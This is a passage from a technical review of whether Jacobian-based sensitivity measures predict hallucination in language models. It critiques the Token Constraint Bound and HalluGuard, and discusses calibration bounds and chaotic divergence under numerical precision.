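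The guarantee holds only for sufficiently long strings. For a model with the dimensions of LLaMA 7B (hidden size 4,096 and 32 layers), the formula gives more strings than exist until $N$ reaches roughly 535, so the guarantee can't apply at shorter lengths. In the team's experiments, transformers learned FIRST reliably at moderate lengths. The bias towards low sensitivity persisted after training.

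Writing out intermediate steps removes much of the difficulty. If a model computes the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, each step depends only on the previous result and one new bit. Hahn and Rofin found that with these steps, the loss surface stayed fairly flat even for strings of around 300 bits. The final answer still depends on every bit, so low sensitivity at each step does not imply low sensitivity overall. Small deviations may also grow from one step to the next.

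### Why calibrated models must hallucinate

The best-known theoretical account of hallucination does not use sensitivity. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) consider facts that no rule could predict, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. They assume that each training document states at most one such fact and that every stated fact is true. The trained model then generates statements without a prompt. It is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability have, on average, that same probability of appearing in real text.

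The argument begins with the facts that the training data lacks. A classical result, the Good–Turing estimate, says that the share of new text stating unseen facts is close to the share of training facts that appear exactly once. Kalai and Vempala call the latter the monofact rate, $\widehat{MF}$. A calibrated model must give unseen statements roughly this much probability in total. But false statements vastly outnumber true ones, and the training data offers no way to tell which unseen ones are true, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

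$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \widehat{MF} - \mathrm{Mis} - \frac{3e^{-s}}{\delta} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $\mathrm{Mis}$ is the degree of miscalibration, $n$ is the number of training documents, and there are at least $e^s$ falsehoods for every fact. If a perfectly calibrated model is trained on a million documents, with a monofact rate of one half, a million falsehoods per fact and $\delta = 0.01$, at least 49% of the statements it generates will be false.

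Smoothness doesn't appear in this bound because the proof never uses a distance between inputs. It treats a model as a set of probabilities over a list of statements. Two networks with the same probabilities hallucinate at the same rate, however much their Jacobians differ. Kalai and Vempala show that the bound is nearly the best possible with a procedure that uses no neural network. The procedure memorises the training facts, divides a total probability of $\widehat{MF}$ evenly among all other statements, and divides the rest evenly among the memorised facts. With high probability, it is close to calibrated and hallucinates no more often than the monofact rate.

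The bound sets a minimum rate of hallucination, but it does not rule out detecting hallucinations. Suppose the memorising procedure has seen 600,000 different facts, there are a trillion other statements, and the monofact rate is again one half. Each memorised fact then has a probability of about one in 1.2 million, and each other statement about one in two trillion, so probability alone separates them. In a real network, sensitivity might separate them too if frequently seen facts lie in flatter regions, but to be useful it would have to add information that the probability does not already provide.

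The bound does little to explain hallucinations about facts that appear many times in training, such as the titles of well-known books, or about arithmetic, which follows rules. Miscalibration weakens the bound, and Kalai and Vempala suggest that post-training may reduce hallucination while worsening calibration. But a weaker lower bound does not guarantee fewer errors. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that miscalibration caused by privacy-preserving training increased hallucination. The 2025 follow-up by Kalai and colleagues extends the theory to include prompts and does not rely on next-word prediction or transformers.

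### Avoiding falsehood by saying very little

A model can escape these limits by not saying anything new. The lower bound in *Innovation* (2026) is nearly proportional to how often a model generates statements absent from its training data. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) gives the extreme example of a model that only ever outputs "I am a language model". This model never hallucinates, but it is almost useless. Its output doesn't depend on the prompt, so its Jacobian is zero everywhere, which is as flat as a model can be.

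Kalavasis and colleagues proved that the conflict between avoiding falsehood and covering the truth extends beyond this example. In their setting, a learner sees only true statements, drawn at random, and the full set of truths is one of a known list of candidates. They ask whether the learner's generator can eventually stop producing falsehoods while remaining able to produce every unseen truth. Failure to cover the unseen truths is called mode collapse.

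Suppose that all statements are numbered, and that either all of them are true or exactly one is false. A cautious generator could always output the statement just after the highest-numbered one it has seen. Once it has passed the false statement, it makes no more errors, but it also never returns to unseen statements with lower numbers. A generator that must cover every true statement has to either include or exclude an unseen statement, such as number 7. That statement may be false or just rare, and no finite set of true examples can show which.

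The theorem shows that for every list of candidates with this kind of ambiguity, no generator that produces text one token at a time, as current language models do, can achieve both goals. Tolerating some errors doesn't always help. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) constructs cases in which a generator that hallucinates at a given rate can cover a certain fraction of the truths, and a higher rate would not increase that fraction.

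The impossibility result no longer holds if the learner also sees false statements labelled as false. Kalavasis and colleagues take this as theoretical support for human feedback after initial training. A sensitivity score cannot replace that feedback, because it can be computed without knowing whether any answer is false.

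## The Jacobian norm at a language model's output layer

The last step of a language model, from the final hidden state to the next-token probabilities, is simple enough that anyone with the model's weights can calculate its Jacobian norm exactly. Liu and colleagues did this in February 2026, mainly for Llama 3.1 8B, and used the norm to define a safety margin, the Token Constraint Bound. The conference version of their paper has a new title, *How Stable Is the Next Token?* (2026).

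### Deriving the norm and the bound

Recall that the logits are $z = Wh$ and that the softmax turns them into probabilities $o$. Raising one token's logit raises its own probability and lowers all the others:

$$\frac{\partial o_i}{\partial z_i} = o_i(1-o_i), \qquad \frac{\partial o_i}{\partial z_j} = -o_i o_j \quad (j \ne i)$$

As a matrix, this is $\mathrm{diag}(o) - oo^\top$, the same softmax factor as in the image classifiers. The derivative of the logits with respect to $h$ is $W$, so

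$$J = \left(\mathrm{diag}(o) - oo^\top\right)W$$

Each row of $W$ is the output embedding $w_i$ of one token. Let $\mu = \sum_j o_j w_j$ be the average of these embeddings, weighted by probability. Row $i$ of the Jacobian is then $o_i w_i - o_i\mu = o_i(w_i - \mu)$, and adding up the squared lengths of the rows gives

$$\lVert J \rVert_F^2 = \sum_i o_i^2\,\lVert w_i - \mu \rVert^2$$

A token adds much to this sum only if it is fairly probable and its embedding lies far from the average. Computing the sum takes only about twice as much arithmetic as computing the logits, because it requires $\mu$ and each token's distance from it, but not every entry of $J$.

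To a first approximation, moving the hidden state by a distance $\lVert\Delta h\rVert$ changes the list of probabilities by at most $\lVert J\rVert_F\lVert\Delta h\rVert$. If we are willing to tolerate a change of size $\epsilon$, the longest safe move is

$$\delta_{\mathrm{TCB}} = \frac{\epsilon}{\lVert J \rVert_F}$$

A large Token Constraint Bound means the mapping is flat. Liu and colleagues expect good prompts to produce both large bounds and correct answers.

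### Certain, torn and clueless

Suppose all the output embeddings have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. If two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each, $\mu$ lies halfway between their embeddings, at a squared distance of 0.5 from both. The squared norm is $2 \times 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, so the norm is 0.5. If 1,000 tokens are equally likely, each squared probability is a millionth and each squared distance is 0.999, so the squared norm is 0.000999 and the norm is about 0.03.

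The table below adds a near-certain prediction. It also lists the effective vocabulary size, $1/\sum_i o_i^2$, which is 1 when a single token has all the probability and $n$ when $n$ tokens share it equally. The last column uses $o_i$ instead of $o_i^2$ as the weights in the formula.

| Probabilities | Effective vocabulary | Jacobian norm | Bound ($\epsilon = 1$) | Sum with weights $o_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
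| 0.99 and 0.01 | 1.02 | 0.02 | 50.5 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 tokens at 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.03 | 31.6 | 0.999 |

The norm is small when the model puts nearly all the probability on one token, and also when it spreads the probability thinly over many. It is large when a few tokens share most of the probability almost equally. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) proves that the spectral norm of the softmax's own Jacobian never exceeds 1/2, and that an even split between two tokens reaches this limit.

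Random vectors with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, which makes the assumption of perpendicular embeddings more plausible. Liu and colleagues treat the entries of $W$ as independent random numbers and derive the same dependence on the probabilities, up to a constant factor. They warn that trained embeddings have structure that this randomness assumption ignores.

The output looks insensitive when the model spreads probability evenly over many tokens, because the bound measures changes in probability by their Euclidean length, which is small when a change is spread over many tokens. For example, if 1,000 tokens are equally likely and all the probability of 500 of them moves evenly to the other 500, half of the total probability has moved, but the length of the change is only about 0.03. Moving the same amount between two tokens, from an even split to certainty, gives a length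 of about 0.71.

*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) instead uses KL divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. For a small change, the divergence equals half the variance of the changes in the logits, with each token weighted by its probability. For small random noise in the hidden state, the expected divergence is proportional to the sum in the last column of the table. The clueless prediction is the most sensitive of the three by this measure. However, if the embeddings are perpendicular and equal in length, the sum depends only on the effective vocabulary size, so it provides no information beyond the model's own probabilities.

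As with image classifiers, the Jacobian norm is small when the model makes a confident error. A lemma in *The Stability of Singular Distribution* (2026) implies that the norm is at most $2(1 - o_{\max})$ times the spectral norm of $W$, where $o_{\max}$ is the highest probability. If the highest probability is 0.999, the norm is at most 0.002 times the spectral norm of $W$.

### What the embeddings add

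Below that ceiling, the norm contains information that the probabilities lack, because it depends on the distances between embeddings. If two tokens each have probability 0.5 and their embeddings are 0.2 apart, the norm is 0.07, compared with 0.5 for perpendicular embeddings. If close embeddings indicate similar meanings, the norm could be lower for a choice between near-synonyms than for a choice between different answers.

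Liu and colleagues checked this dependence in a simulation. They kept the probabilities fixed and moved the embeddings of the ten strongest competitors halfway towards the top token's embedding, or away from it by the same distance. For 90% of prompts, moving them closer raised the bound and moving them away lowered it. This confirms what the formula implies but does not show that the distances help predict errors. The paper's example of a confident but unstable answer ("cement", with a probability of 95% and a bound of 1.8) is conceptual, not measured.

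### How far the hidden state can really move

Liu and colleagues define $\epsilon$ as a small tolerance but set it to 1 in all their experiments. A change of size 1 is very large for a list of probabilities. If there are only two tokens, each with probability 0.5, the largest possible change is about 0.71, so a tolerance of 1 would allow the model to become certain of either answer.

The first-order approximation is also poor over long distances. In the near-certain case above, the two logits differ by 4.6, and moving the hidden state directly from one embedding towards the other closes that gap by $\sqrt{2}$ per unit. The top answer therefore changes after a move of 3.25, far less than the bound of 50.5. As in the Kennedy and Nixon example, the mapping is almost flat at the starting point and much steeper on the way to the tie.

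The choice of $\epsilon$ doesn't affect how prompts rank, and the paper says that it analyses only relative differences. But the bounds it reports are best read as inverse norms, and not as distances that the hidden state can safely travel. The true distance is easy to find at this layer. Because the logits are a linear function of $h$, the shortest move that makes token $j$ tie with the top token $k$ is exactly

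$$\frac{z_k - z_j}{\lVert w_k - w_j \rVert}$$

The smallest of these values over all competitors is the distance to the nearest change of answer. It requires no Jacobian.

### The correlations change with confidence

Based on the worked example, the bound should behave differently for confident and uncertain predictions. Liu and colleagues found this difference using two sets of prompts, one with 309 varied prompts and one with 360 prompts they had altered to produce confident predictions. The logit margin is the gap between the two highest logits.

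| Correlation of the bound with | 309 varied prompts | 360 high-confidence prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Effective vocabulary size | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| Logit margin | −0.40 | 0.62 |

On the varied prompts, the bound closely tracked the number of tokens the model was choosing between. The paper's theory explains this. When many tokens share the probability, the bound grows roughly with the square root of the effective vocabulary size, so quadrupling the number of candidates roughly doubles it. On the high-confidence prompts, the bound instead grew with the top token's margin over the others. The theory predicts exponential growth here, with each additional unit of margin multiplying the bound by about 2.7.

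Given these results, a rule that trusts predictions with a low norm would trust both confident predictions and those where the model is choosing among hundreds of tokens. Having many options doesn't always mean the model is ignorant, since many words may suit the start of a story. On a factual question, however, it is a reason for doubt, and entropy would be high. A user could first separate confident from uncertain predictions and then apply the norm within each group, but that requires the confidence score that the norm was supposed to improve on.

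### Improving prompts

The case for the bound rests largely on a prompt-engineering experiment by Liu and colleagues. They took questions from MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and GSM8K (school-level mathematics problems) and ran each one several times with a baseline prompt. They classed questions as "very confident" if accuracy was high and stable and the bound was large, and as "ambiguous" if accuracy was low or unstable, or if the bound was small or unstable. They then rewrote the instructions and worked examples to try to raise both accuracy and the bound.

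To test robustness, they paraphrased questions, replaced words with synonyms, and reordered or swapped the worked examples. Worst-case accuracy in the table below is accuracy under these changes.

| Question set | Accuracy | Average bound | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, very confident | 0.90 → 0.95 | 771.5 → 1,025.2 | 0.80 → 0.90 |
| GSM8K, very confident | 0.85 → 0.92 | 2,407.0 → 4,410.8 | 0.75 → 0.85 |
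| MMLU, ambiguous | 0.40 → 0.70 | 1,983.0 → 2,734.0 | 0.15 → 0.30 |
| GSM8K, ambiguous | 0.35 → 0.65 | 3,412.8 → 6,625.5 | 0.10 → 0.45 |

All three measures improved in every set, but the paper describes these results as "illustrative of observed trends", so it is unclear how literally to take the numbers. Because the team deliberately worked on accuracy and the bound together, the experiment can't show that a larger bound made the answers more accurate or more robust. Better worked examples could have improved both the bound and the answers. Some improvement was also likely by chance, because questions chosen for their low scores tend to do better on a second run.

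Comparing the sets with one another gives the opposite result. With the baseline prompts, the average bound for the ambiguous MMLU questions was more than twice that for the very confident ones, although the model answered far fewer of them correctly. The GSM8K sets show the same pattern. The effective vocabulary size averaged close to 1 in all four sets, and Liu and colleagues note that the model can be confidently wrong.

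These averages are the closest the paper comes to testing whether the bound predicts correct answers. The paper reports no correlation between the bound and correctness across questions, and no AUROC, in either the main text or the appendices. A single prompt can also shift the averages a lot, because the bound has no upper limit. One prompt with a bound of 50,000 would add 500 to an average over 100 prompts.

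A second experiment compared two ways of choosing prompts. One minimised perplexity, which here meant picking the prompt that gave the target answer the highest probability. The other optimised accuracy and the bound together.

| Method | Accuracy | Average bound | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline prompt | 0.55 | 15.4 | 0.25 |
| Chosen by perplexity | 0.70 | 18.2 | 0.40 |
| Chosen by accuracy and bound | 0.72 | 35.8 | 0.65 |

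The two methods reached almost the same accuracy on unchanged prompts, but the one that used the bound was much more accurate when the prompts changed. This is the paper's best evidence that the bound is related to brittleness. The evidence would be stronger with a third method that optimised accuracy alone, because the gain may come from selecting for accuracy and not from the bound. The bounds here are around a hundred times smaller than those in the first experiment, and the paper does not explain why.

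### A wrong answer with a bound of 49,450

Liu and colleagues also studied one GSM8K problem in detail. Felix earns $0.25 for each branch he trims, and he earns $60 from trimming 12 trees. The question asks for the average number of branches he trimmed per tree. He trimmed 240 branches, so the answer is 20.

With a baseline prompt containing algebraic worked examples, the model was right every time. Adding an irrelevant remark that Felix works seven days a week reduced accuracy to zero. Six more prompts that kept the remark but varied the instructions or examples also failed.

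| Prompt | Accuracy | Bound | Effective vocabulary | Logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% | 8.20 | 1.54 | 3.25 |
| Remark, with an instruction to use algebra | 0% | 10.38 | 1.33 | 3.62 |
| Remark, with an instruction to think step by step | 0% | 10.95 | 1.44 | 2.09 |
| Remark only | 0% | 46.97 | 1.04 | 5.23 |
| Remark, with an instruction to use formal language | 0% | 58.28 | 1.04 | 5.32 |
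| Remark, with the model told it is a mathematician | 0% | 62.14 | 1.03 | 5.98 |
| Remark, with algebra and a near-identical worked example | 0% | 103.87 | 1.02 | 5.55 |
| Remark, with algebra and no worked examples | 0% | 49,450.23 | 1.00 | 11.29 |

The only prompt answered correctly has the smallest bound. A detector that scored flatter predictions as more reliable would rate all seven failures as more reliable than the correct answer. Since every failing prompt contains the same misleading remark, the table amounts to seven versions of one error and can't show how often this happens. It is still a clear counterexample to the idea that a large safety margin indicates a correct answer.

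Liu and colleagues present this result as a strength of their measure because it shows how strongly the model favors a wrong answer. This is useful to someone who already knows the answer is wrong, but to anyone else the prompt with a bound of 49,450 would look like the safest of the eight.

The bound also adds very little information beyond confidence here. Ranking the prompts by decreasing effective vocabulary gives almost the same order as ranking them by increasing bound; only the two prompts near 10 change places. The bound greatly exaggerates the differences in stability. The most extreme failure has a bound about 6,000 times that of the baseline, but its logit margin is only 3.5 times as large. If the competing embeddings are about equally far apart in both cases, the hidden state would have to move roughly 3.5 times as far to change the answer.

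Where the team took the measurement may explain some of this. For GSM8K, they usually computed the bound just before the first token of the final number, after the model had written out its reasoning. If that reasoning has arrived at 140, then "140" is the obvious next token and the mapping will be very flat. The norm at that point may mostly reflect how clearly the preceding text determines the number, while the mistake occurred many tokens earlier.

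### Unrelated prefixes and repeated words

Two smaller tests also fit poorly with the hypothesis that large bounds indicate good context. In one, Liu and colleagues wrote 16 prefixes for the same continuation and measured each one's semantic distance from a target prefix. The bound at the first generated token rose with that distance, and a linear fit explained 91% of the variation. Liu and colleagues treat this as evidence that the bound reflects meaning. But if prefixes close to the target provide the better context, they should have the largest bounds under the hypothesis, and they had the smallest.

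In the other test, the team asked the model to repeat "banana" five times and then say that it had finished, and tracked the bound as the model generated text. Sharp dips in the bound often coincided with jumps in the probability of the second-best token. These dips mark moments when the model could easily have chosen a different token, but the second-best probability is available without computing a Jacobian. Later, the bound stayed high and steady while the model was stuck in a repetitive loop. The mapping was flat because the next word was easy to predict, even though the output was a failure.

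### The layers below

By the chain rule, the sensitivity of the probabilities to the prompt is

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial x} = J\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}$$

where $x$ stands for the prompt's embeddings. The bound leaves out the second factor, which covers every layer below the last. Suppose one prompt has an output-layer norm of 0.02, but the layers below stretch a small change by a factor of 100. The change in the probabilities can then be up to twice the size of the change in the prompt. Another prompt with a norm of 0.5 and no stretching below would be less sensitive overall, although its bound is 25 times smaller.

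A single norm also gives one number for all directions in the hidden state, whereas rewording a prompt moves the hidden state in a particular direction. In ten open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Xu replaced part of the final hidden state with its average value and compared the effects of changes of equal length. Changes along the 5% of directions that the output matrix amplifies least moved the logits less than random changes did, but on average they altered the predicted probabilities several times as much.

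This happens because the leading candidates differ from each other along these directions, while the rest of the vocabulary hardly differs. After "She poured the milk into the", a small shift in the gap between "cup" and "glass" can change the predicted word, but a large shift in the gap between two implausible words does not. A tenth of the documents accounted for most of the extra loss. Xu measured how well the models predicted the next token of ordinary text, so his results do not show whether sensitivity along these directions predicts false answers.

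No independent team appears to have replicated the Token Constraint Bound experiments, and Liu and colleagues call for tests on more models and on intermediate layers. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) computed exact Jacobians for a larger part of the network, from a middle layer to the final layer, in four open models. Their prompts ranged from encyclopedia text to Python code. They found that the singular values of the average Jacobian, which measure how much it stretches its main directions, can differ greatly from those of the Jacobians for individual prompts. The average is therefore a poor guide to how sensitive a model is at any one prompt.

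*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) computes a "detached" Jacobian from the input embeddings to the output, in models with up to 70 billion parameters. This Jacobian reproduces the model's computation on one input as a single matrix, so its norm isn't an ordinary measure of sensitivity. Both papers use their matrices to interpret what models compute. Testing the reliability proposal properly would require calculating ordinary Jacobians for a large set of graded questions and checking whether their norms separate right from wrong answers of equal confidence.

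## How small differences grow over a long answer

The measurements so far cover single predictions, but an answer may contain hundreds of tokens, and each token becomes part of the input to the next step. A disturbance too small to matter at one step could therefore grow large by the end.

### Multiplying the Jacobians of successive steps

Suppose generation is a repeated update of a hidden state, and let $J_t$ be the Jacobian of step $t$. To a first approximation, an initial difference $\Delta h_0$ becomes, after $T$ steps,

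$$\Delta h_T \approx J_T J_{T-1} \cdots J_1\, \Delta h_0$$

The spectral norm of a product of matrices is at most the product of their spectral norms. If no step stretches a difference by more than a factor of 1.01, then 100 steps stretch it by at most $1.01^{100} \approx 2.7$. With a factor of 1.05 per step, the limit is about 131. Small differences in the per-step norm can therefore greatly change the worst-case growth over a long answer.

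The worst case requires every step to stretch the direction that the previous steps have already stretched most. Suppose odd-numbered steps double a difference in one direction and halve it in another, and even-numbered steps do the reverse. Each pair of steps then leaves every difference unchanged. But each step has a norm of 2, so multiplying the norms gives a bound of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, after 100 steps. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) reports this problem in a model that receives a blend of token embeddings as its next input. The step-by-step bound was valid, but it could not distinguish chaos from a repeating cycle.

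In ordinary generation, the model passes on a single token rather than a blend. If the two leading logits are 2.0 and 1.9, greedy decoding picks the same token after any disturbance that changes the gap by less than 0.1. The next step then receives the same embedding, so the disturbance does not reach it through the chosen token. A slightly larger disturbance can swap the token, and the next input then jumps to a different embedding. The derivative of the chosen token is zero except at a tie, where it does not exist.

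Disturbances can still travel through attention, which lets each new position read vectors that the model stored for earlier positions, so a change to the prompt can affect every later step. However, in a standard transformer, later positions do not read the final layer's hidden states. Under greedy decoding, the Jacobian from one final hidden state to the next is therefore zero except at ties, and multiplying these Jacobians would predict that differences never grow.

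### HalluGuard's risk bound

Zeng and colleagues built their theory of hallucination, and a detector called HalluGuard, around the growth of differences from step to step. They represent each answer as a vector that encodes its meaning. If $u^*$ is the vector of the true answer, $u_h$ that of one sampled answer and $\mathbb{E}[u_h]$ the average over samples, then

$$\lVert u^* - u_h \rVert \le \lVert u^* - \mathbb{E}[u_h] \rVert + \lVert u_h - \mathbb{E}[u_h] \rVert$$

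They call the distance from the truth to the average answer the data-driven term, and the distance from the average to this particular answer the reasoning-driven term. The split resembles the one between bias and variance in the image studies. The reasoning-driven term is zero for a model that always names Sydney as Australia's capital, but it is also zero for a model that makes the same reasoning mistake every time. Despite their names, the terms therefore don't show whether an error came from the data or from the reasoning.

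The theory assumes that the answer vectors have a finite average squared length, that editing one token moves a vector by only a limited amount, and that the average vector changes smoothly with the model's internal state. The last assumption is reasonable for sampled text, because the probabilities of different answers can shift gradually even though each answer is discrete. But the theory also uses Jacobians of individual steps, and a smoothly changing average does not guarantee that these Jacobians exist.

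Those step Jacobians enter through a growth rate $\beta$, chosen so that the norm of their product is at most $e^{\beta T}$. With a factor of 1.05 per step, $\beta$ is about 0.049. If $N$ is the number of sampled answers, $\epsilon$ an error tolerance, and $\alpha$ and $C$ are constants, the claimed limit is

$$\lVert u_h - \mathbb{E}[u_h] \rVert \le N e^{-N\epsilon^2/C}\,\alpha\left(e^{\beta T} - 1\right)$$

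This inequality can't hold in general. One counterexample is a model that gives one of two answers with equal probability, whatever small disturbance it receives. The disturbance doesn't grow, so $\beta$ can be zero and the right-hand side is zero, yet every sampled answer lies some distance from the average. The right-hand side also shrinks towards zero as $N$ increases, although drawing more samples doesn't bring any one answer closer to the average. The factor $e^{\beta T}$ is better read as a hypothesis about how errors grow than as a proven limit.

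Zeng and colleagues tested the shape of the bound against simulated error curves. They made these curves by adding random noise to the bound's own two components, so the close match they report was almost inevitable.

One of their case studies shows a different way for errors to spread. In the problem, John saves $3 a day for four weeks and buys a $12 toy, so he has $72 left. The model treated four weeks as 40 days, calculated 3 × 40 = 120, and answered $108. Its arithmetic after the first mistake was correct. An error like this can reach the final answer without any sensitivity to small disturbances, and a model that misread the question the same way each time would give the same wrong answer each time.

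### What the score computes

HalluGuard scores an answer with

$$\det(\mathcal{K}) + \log \sigma_{\max} - \log \kappa^2$$

In the theory, $\mathcal{K}$ comes from the neural tangent kernel, which compares how a network's outputs for two inputs respond to changes in its parameters. The determinant $\det(\mathcal{K})$ is the product of the matrix's eigenvalues, and $\kappa$ is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. The term $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest spectral norm of any step Jacobian.

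In their experiments, Zeng and colleagues use a much simpler method. For each question, they sample ten answers at a temperature of 0.5 and take the middle layer's hidden state at the last token of each answer. They clip extreme values, pass the vectors through small trained projection layers, and compute eigenvalues from the resulting matrix. They use the sampled answers as a substitute for disturbing the model, and they compute no gradients with respect to parameters.

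The description of the experiments gives no method for obtaining $\sigma_{\max}$. The appendix recommends estimating it from the norms of the step Jacobians, but the main text calls that calculation intractable for large models.

Two answers with vectors of length 1 illustrate what the rest of the score measures. Their dot product $c$ is close to 1 when the answers are similar, and the matrix of dot products has eigenvalues $1 + c$ and $1 - c$.

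| Answers | $\det(\mathcal{K})$ | $\kappa$ | $\det(\mathcal{K}) - \log \kappa^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar ($c = 0.9$) | 0.19 | 19 | −5.70 |
| Different ($c = 0.1$) | 0.99 | 1.22 | 0.59 |

Both parts of the score rise when the answers differ. The method may therefore mainly measure disagreement between samples, much like Eigenscore, which uses the spread of hidden states.

Another experiment in the paper supports this reading. Zeng and colleagues replaced the model's hidden states with vectors from three separate text encoders, which have no access to the model's internals. On RAGTruth, a test of answers based on retrieved documents, the AUROC for the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ fell only from 0.846 to between 0.814 and 0.827, so most of the signal was available from the text of the answers.

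### Two risks with opposite signs

In the theory, a large $\sigma_{\max}$ is a risk because differences grow faster, and a large $\kappa$ is a risk because the output varies more under disturbance, but the score adds one and subtracts the other.

| Quantity | Effect of a larger value in the theory | Sign in the score |
|---|---|---|
| $\sigma_{\max}$ | Faster growth, so more risk | Plus |
| $\kappa$ | More variance, so more risk | Minus |
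| $\det(\mathcal{K})$ | Smaller error limit in the main text, larger in the appendix | Plus |

$\kappa$ has the wrong sign if a high score means high risk, and $\sigma_{\max}$ does if a high score means a reliable answer. Reversing the whole score would not fix this, since that reverses both signs.

Zeng and colleagues never state whether a high score means more risk or less. In their case studies, they describe the score's components as rising while errors build up, which suggests that a high score means more risk. But they also describe the determinant as a measure of how adequate the model's representation is, and the $\kappa$ term as a penalty for instability, which suggests the opposite. Their appendix recommends rescaling each component before adding them, but this doesn't resolve the conflict.

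The conflict would matter little in practice if $\sigma_{\max}$ barely varied between answers, because the other two terms would then determine the ranking. But then the detector's success would not be evidence that step Jacobians predict hallucination.

### Detection results

Zeng and colleagues report that $\log \sigma_{\max} - \log \kappa^2$ has a correlation of 0.88 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and 0.39 on SQuAD, where models answer questions about a passage. For the determinant, the correlations are 0.42 on MATH-500 and 0.84 on SQuAD. The researchers take this as evidence that the stability terms capture reasoning errors and the determinant captures factual errors. But they describe the numbers only as correlations with "task families", which are not quantities, so the second variable is unclear. A related analysis in the appendix correlates the components with AUROC,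 so the numbers may show how the components vary with overall detection performance, not whether unstable answers are more often wrong.

HalluGuard beat the 11 other detectors in the paper's main tests. The table gives AUROCs on RAGTruth for HalluGuard and the runner-up in each of these comparisons, Inside, which introduced Eigenscore.

| Model | Word-overlap labels: HalluGuard / Inside | Judge labels: HalluGuard / Inside |
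|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.755 / 0.734 | 0.624 / 0.620 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.801 / 0.795 | 0.710 / 0.661 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.823 / 0.753 | 0.649 / 0.646 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.846 / 0.777 | 0.718 / 0.661 |

The paper's main results use word-overlap labels, which can raise a detector's score for tracking answer length. With judge labels, every score in the table is lower, and HalluGuard's lead on Mistral falls from 0.070 to 0.003.

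The team also used detectors to choose between candidate answers during generation. On MATH-500, HalluGuard raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 72.7% to 81.0%. The energy score, a simpler confidence measure, raised it to 78.0%, achieving nearly two-thirds of HalluGuard's gain.

No experiment isolates the effect of $\sigma_{\max}$. The only ablation of a single stability term removed $\log \kappa^2$, which roughly doubled the error on MATH-500, from 0.019 to 0.038. The only direct measurement of step Jacobians used the 117-million-parameter GPT-2-small over at most 18 generation steps. Zeng and colleagues report that $\log \sigma_{\max} - \log \kappa^2$ closely followed the measured norms. Some agreement is expected because $\sigma_{\max}$ is defined as the largest of those norms. The check also did not involve right and wrong answers.

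### Differences stay hidden, then jump

Physicists measure the growth of small differences with the Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$. If two nearby paths start a distance $d_0$ apart, their distance after $t$ steps is roughly

$$d(t) \approx d_0 e^{\lambda t}$$

A positive exponent means that small differences grow, and is a standard sign of chaos. The exponent describes the actual growth, whereas HalluGuard's $\beta$ sets an upper limit on it.

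Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, looked for this growth in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. They added tiny random disturbances to a prompt's embeddings, generated text by greedy decoding, and compared the runs' hidden states. In about 90% of pairs, both runs began with the same tokens, and the distance between their hidden states sometimes shrank, which gave a negative exponent. Once a token differed, the runs separated quickly. Exponential curves fitted this pattern poorly, so they also recorded how many tokens passed before the first difference.

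Their Jacobians show that a product of norms can be misleading even within a single forward pass. The spectral norms of the attention and feed-forward blocks, the two main parts of each layer, exceeded 1 throughout the network, so multiplying them would predict growth from the first layer to the last. But a small disturbance to one token grew only in the early layers, levelled off in the middle and shrank near the end. The blocks' norms leave out the normalisation steps, which counteract the growth.

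In another experiment, Jaca and colleagues limited how far back the model could attend. With windows of intermediate size, the runs never diverged. The disturbance was too weak to change the first few tokens, and the altered prompt then fell outside the attention window. This supports the idea that attention carries differences forward until they are large enough to change a token. The team measured how the runs separated but did not measure whether their answers were correct.

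Researchers have measured positive Lyapunov exponents in less typical systems. *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025) reports an exponent of 0.196 for a small language model with recurrent attention, which means small differences grow by about 22% per step. Despite this mild chaos, the model predicted text nearly as well as GPT-2, with a validation loss of 5.67 compared with 5.58. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) still lists measuring a Lyapunov exponent in language models as an open problem.

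### Rounding errors as a natural experiment

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different sums. The order depends on the hardware and on how many requests a server processes together. Small numerical differences therefore arise in every language model during normal use, and researchers can study their effects without adding noise.

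Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models on five sets of mathematics and programming problems, using greedy decoding and 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, more than 90% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers on MATH-500 diverged somewhere across the 12 runs. With the more precise 32-bit format, 2.2% did.

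The runs began to diverge where two tokens were almost tied. In one example, a run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Another run gave them 46.64% and 46.65%, so it produced "have" and continued with different text.

Other comparisons show similar rates. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) found that switching between two 16-bit formats changed the output for 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and the test. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) examines a technique that speeds up generation by checking four proposed tokens at once. The technique changed 32% of outputs within 64 tokens and 60% within 128, while repeating the original procedure changed none.

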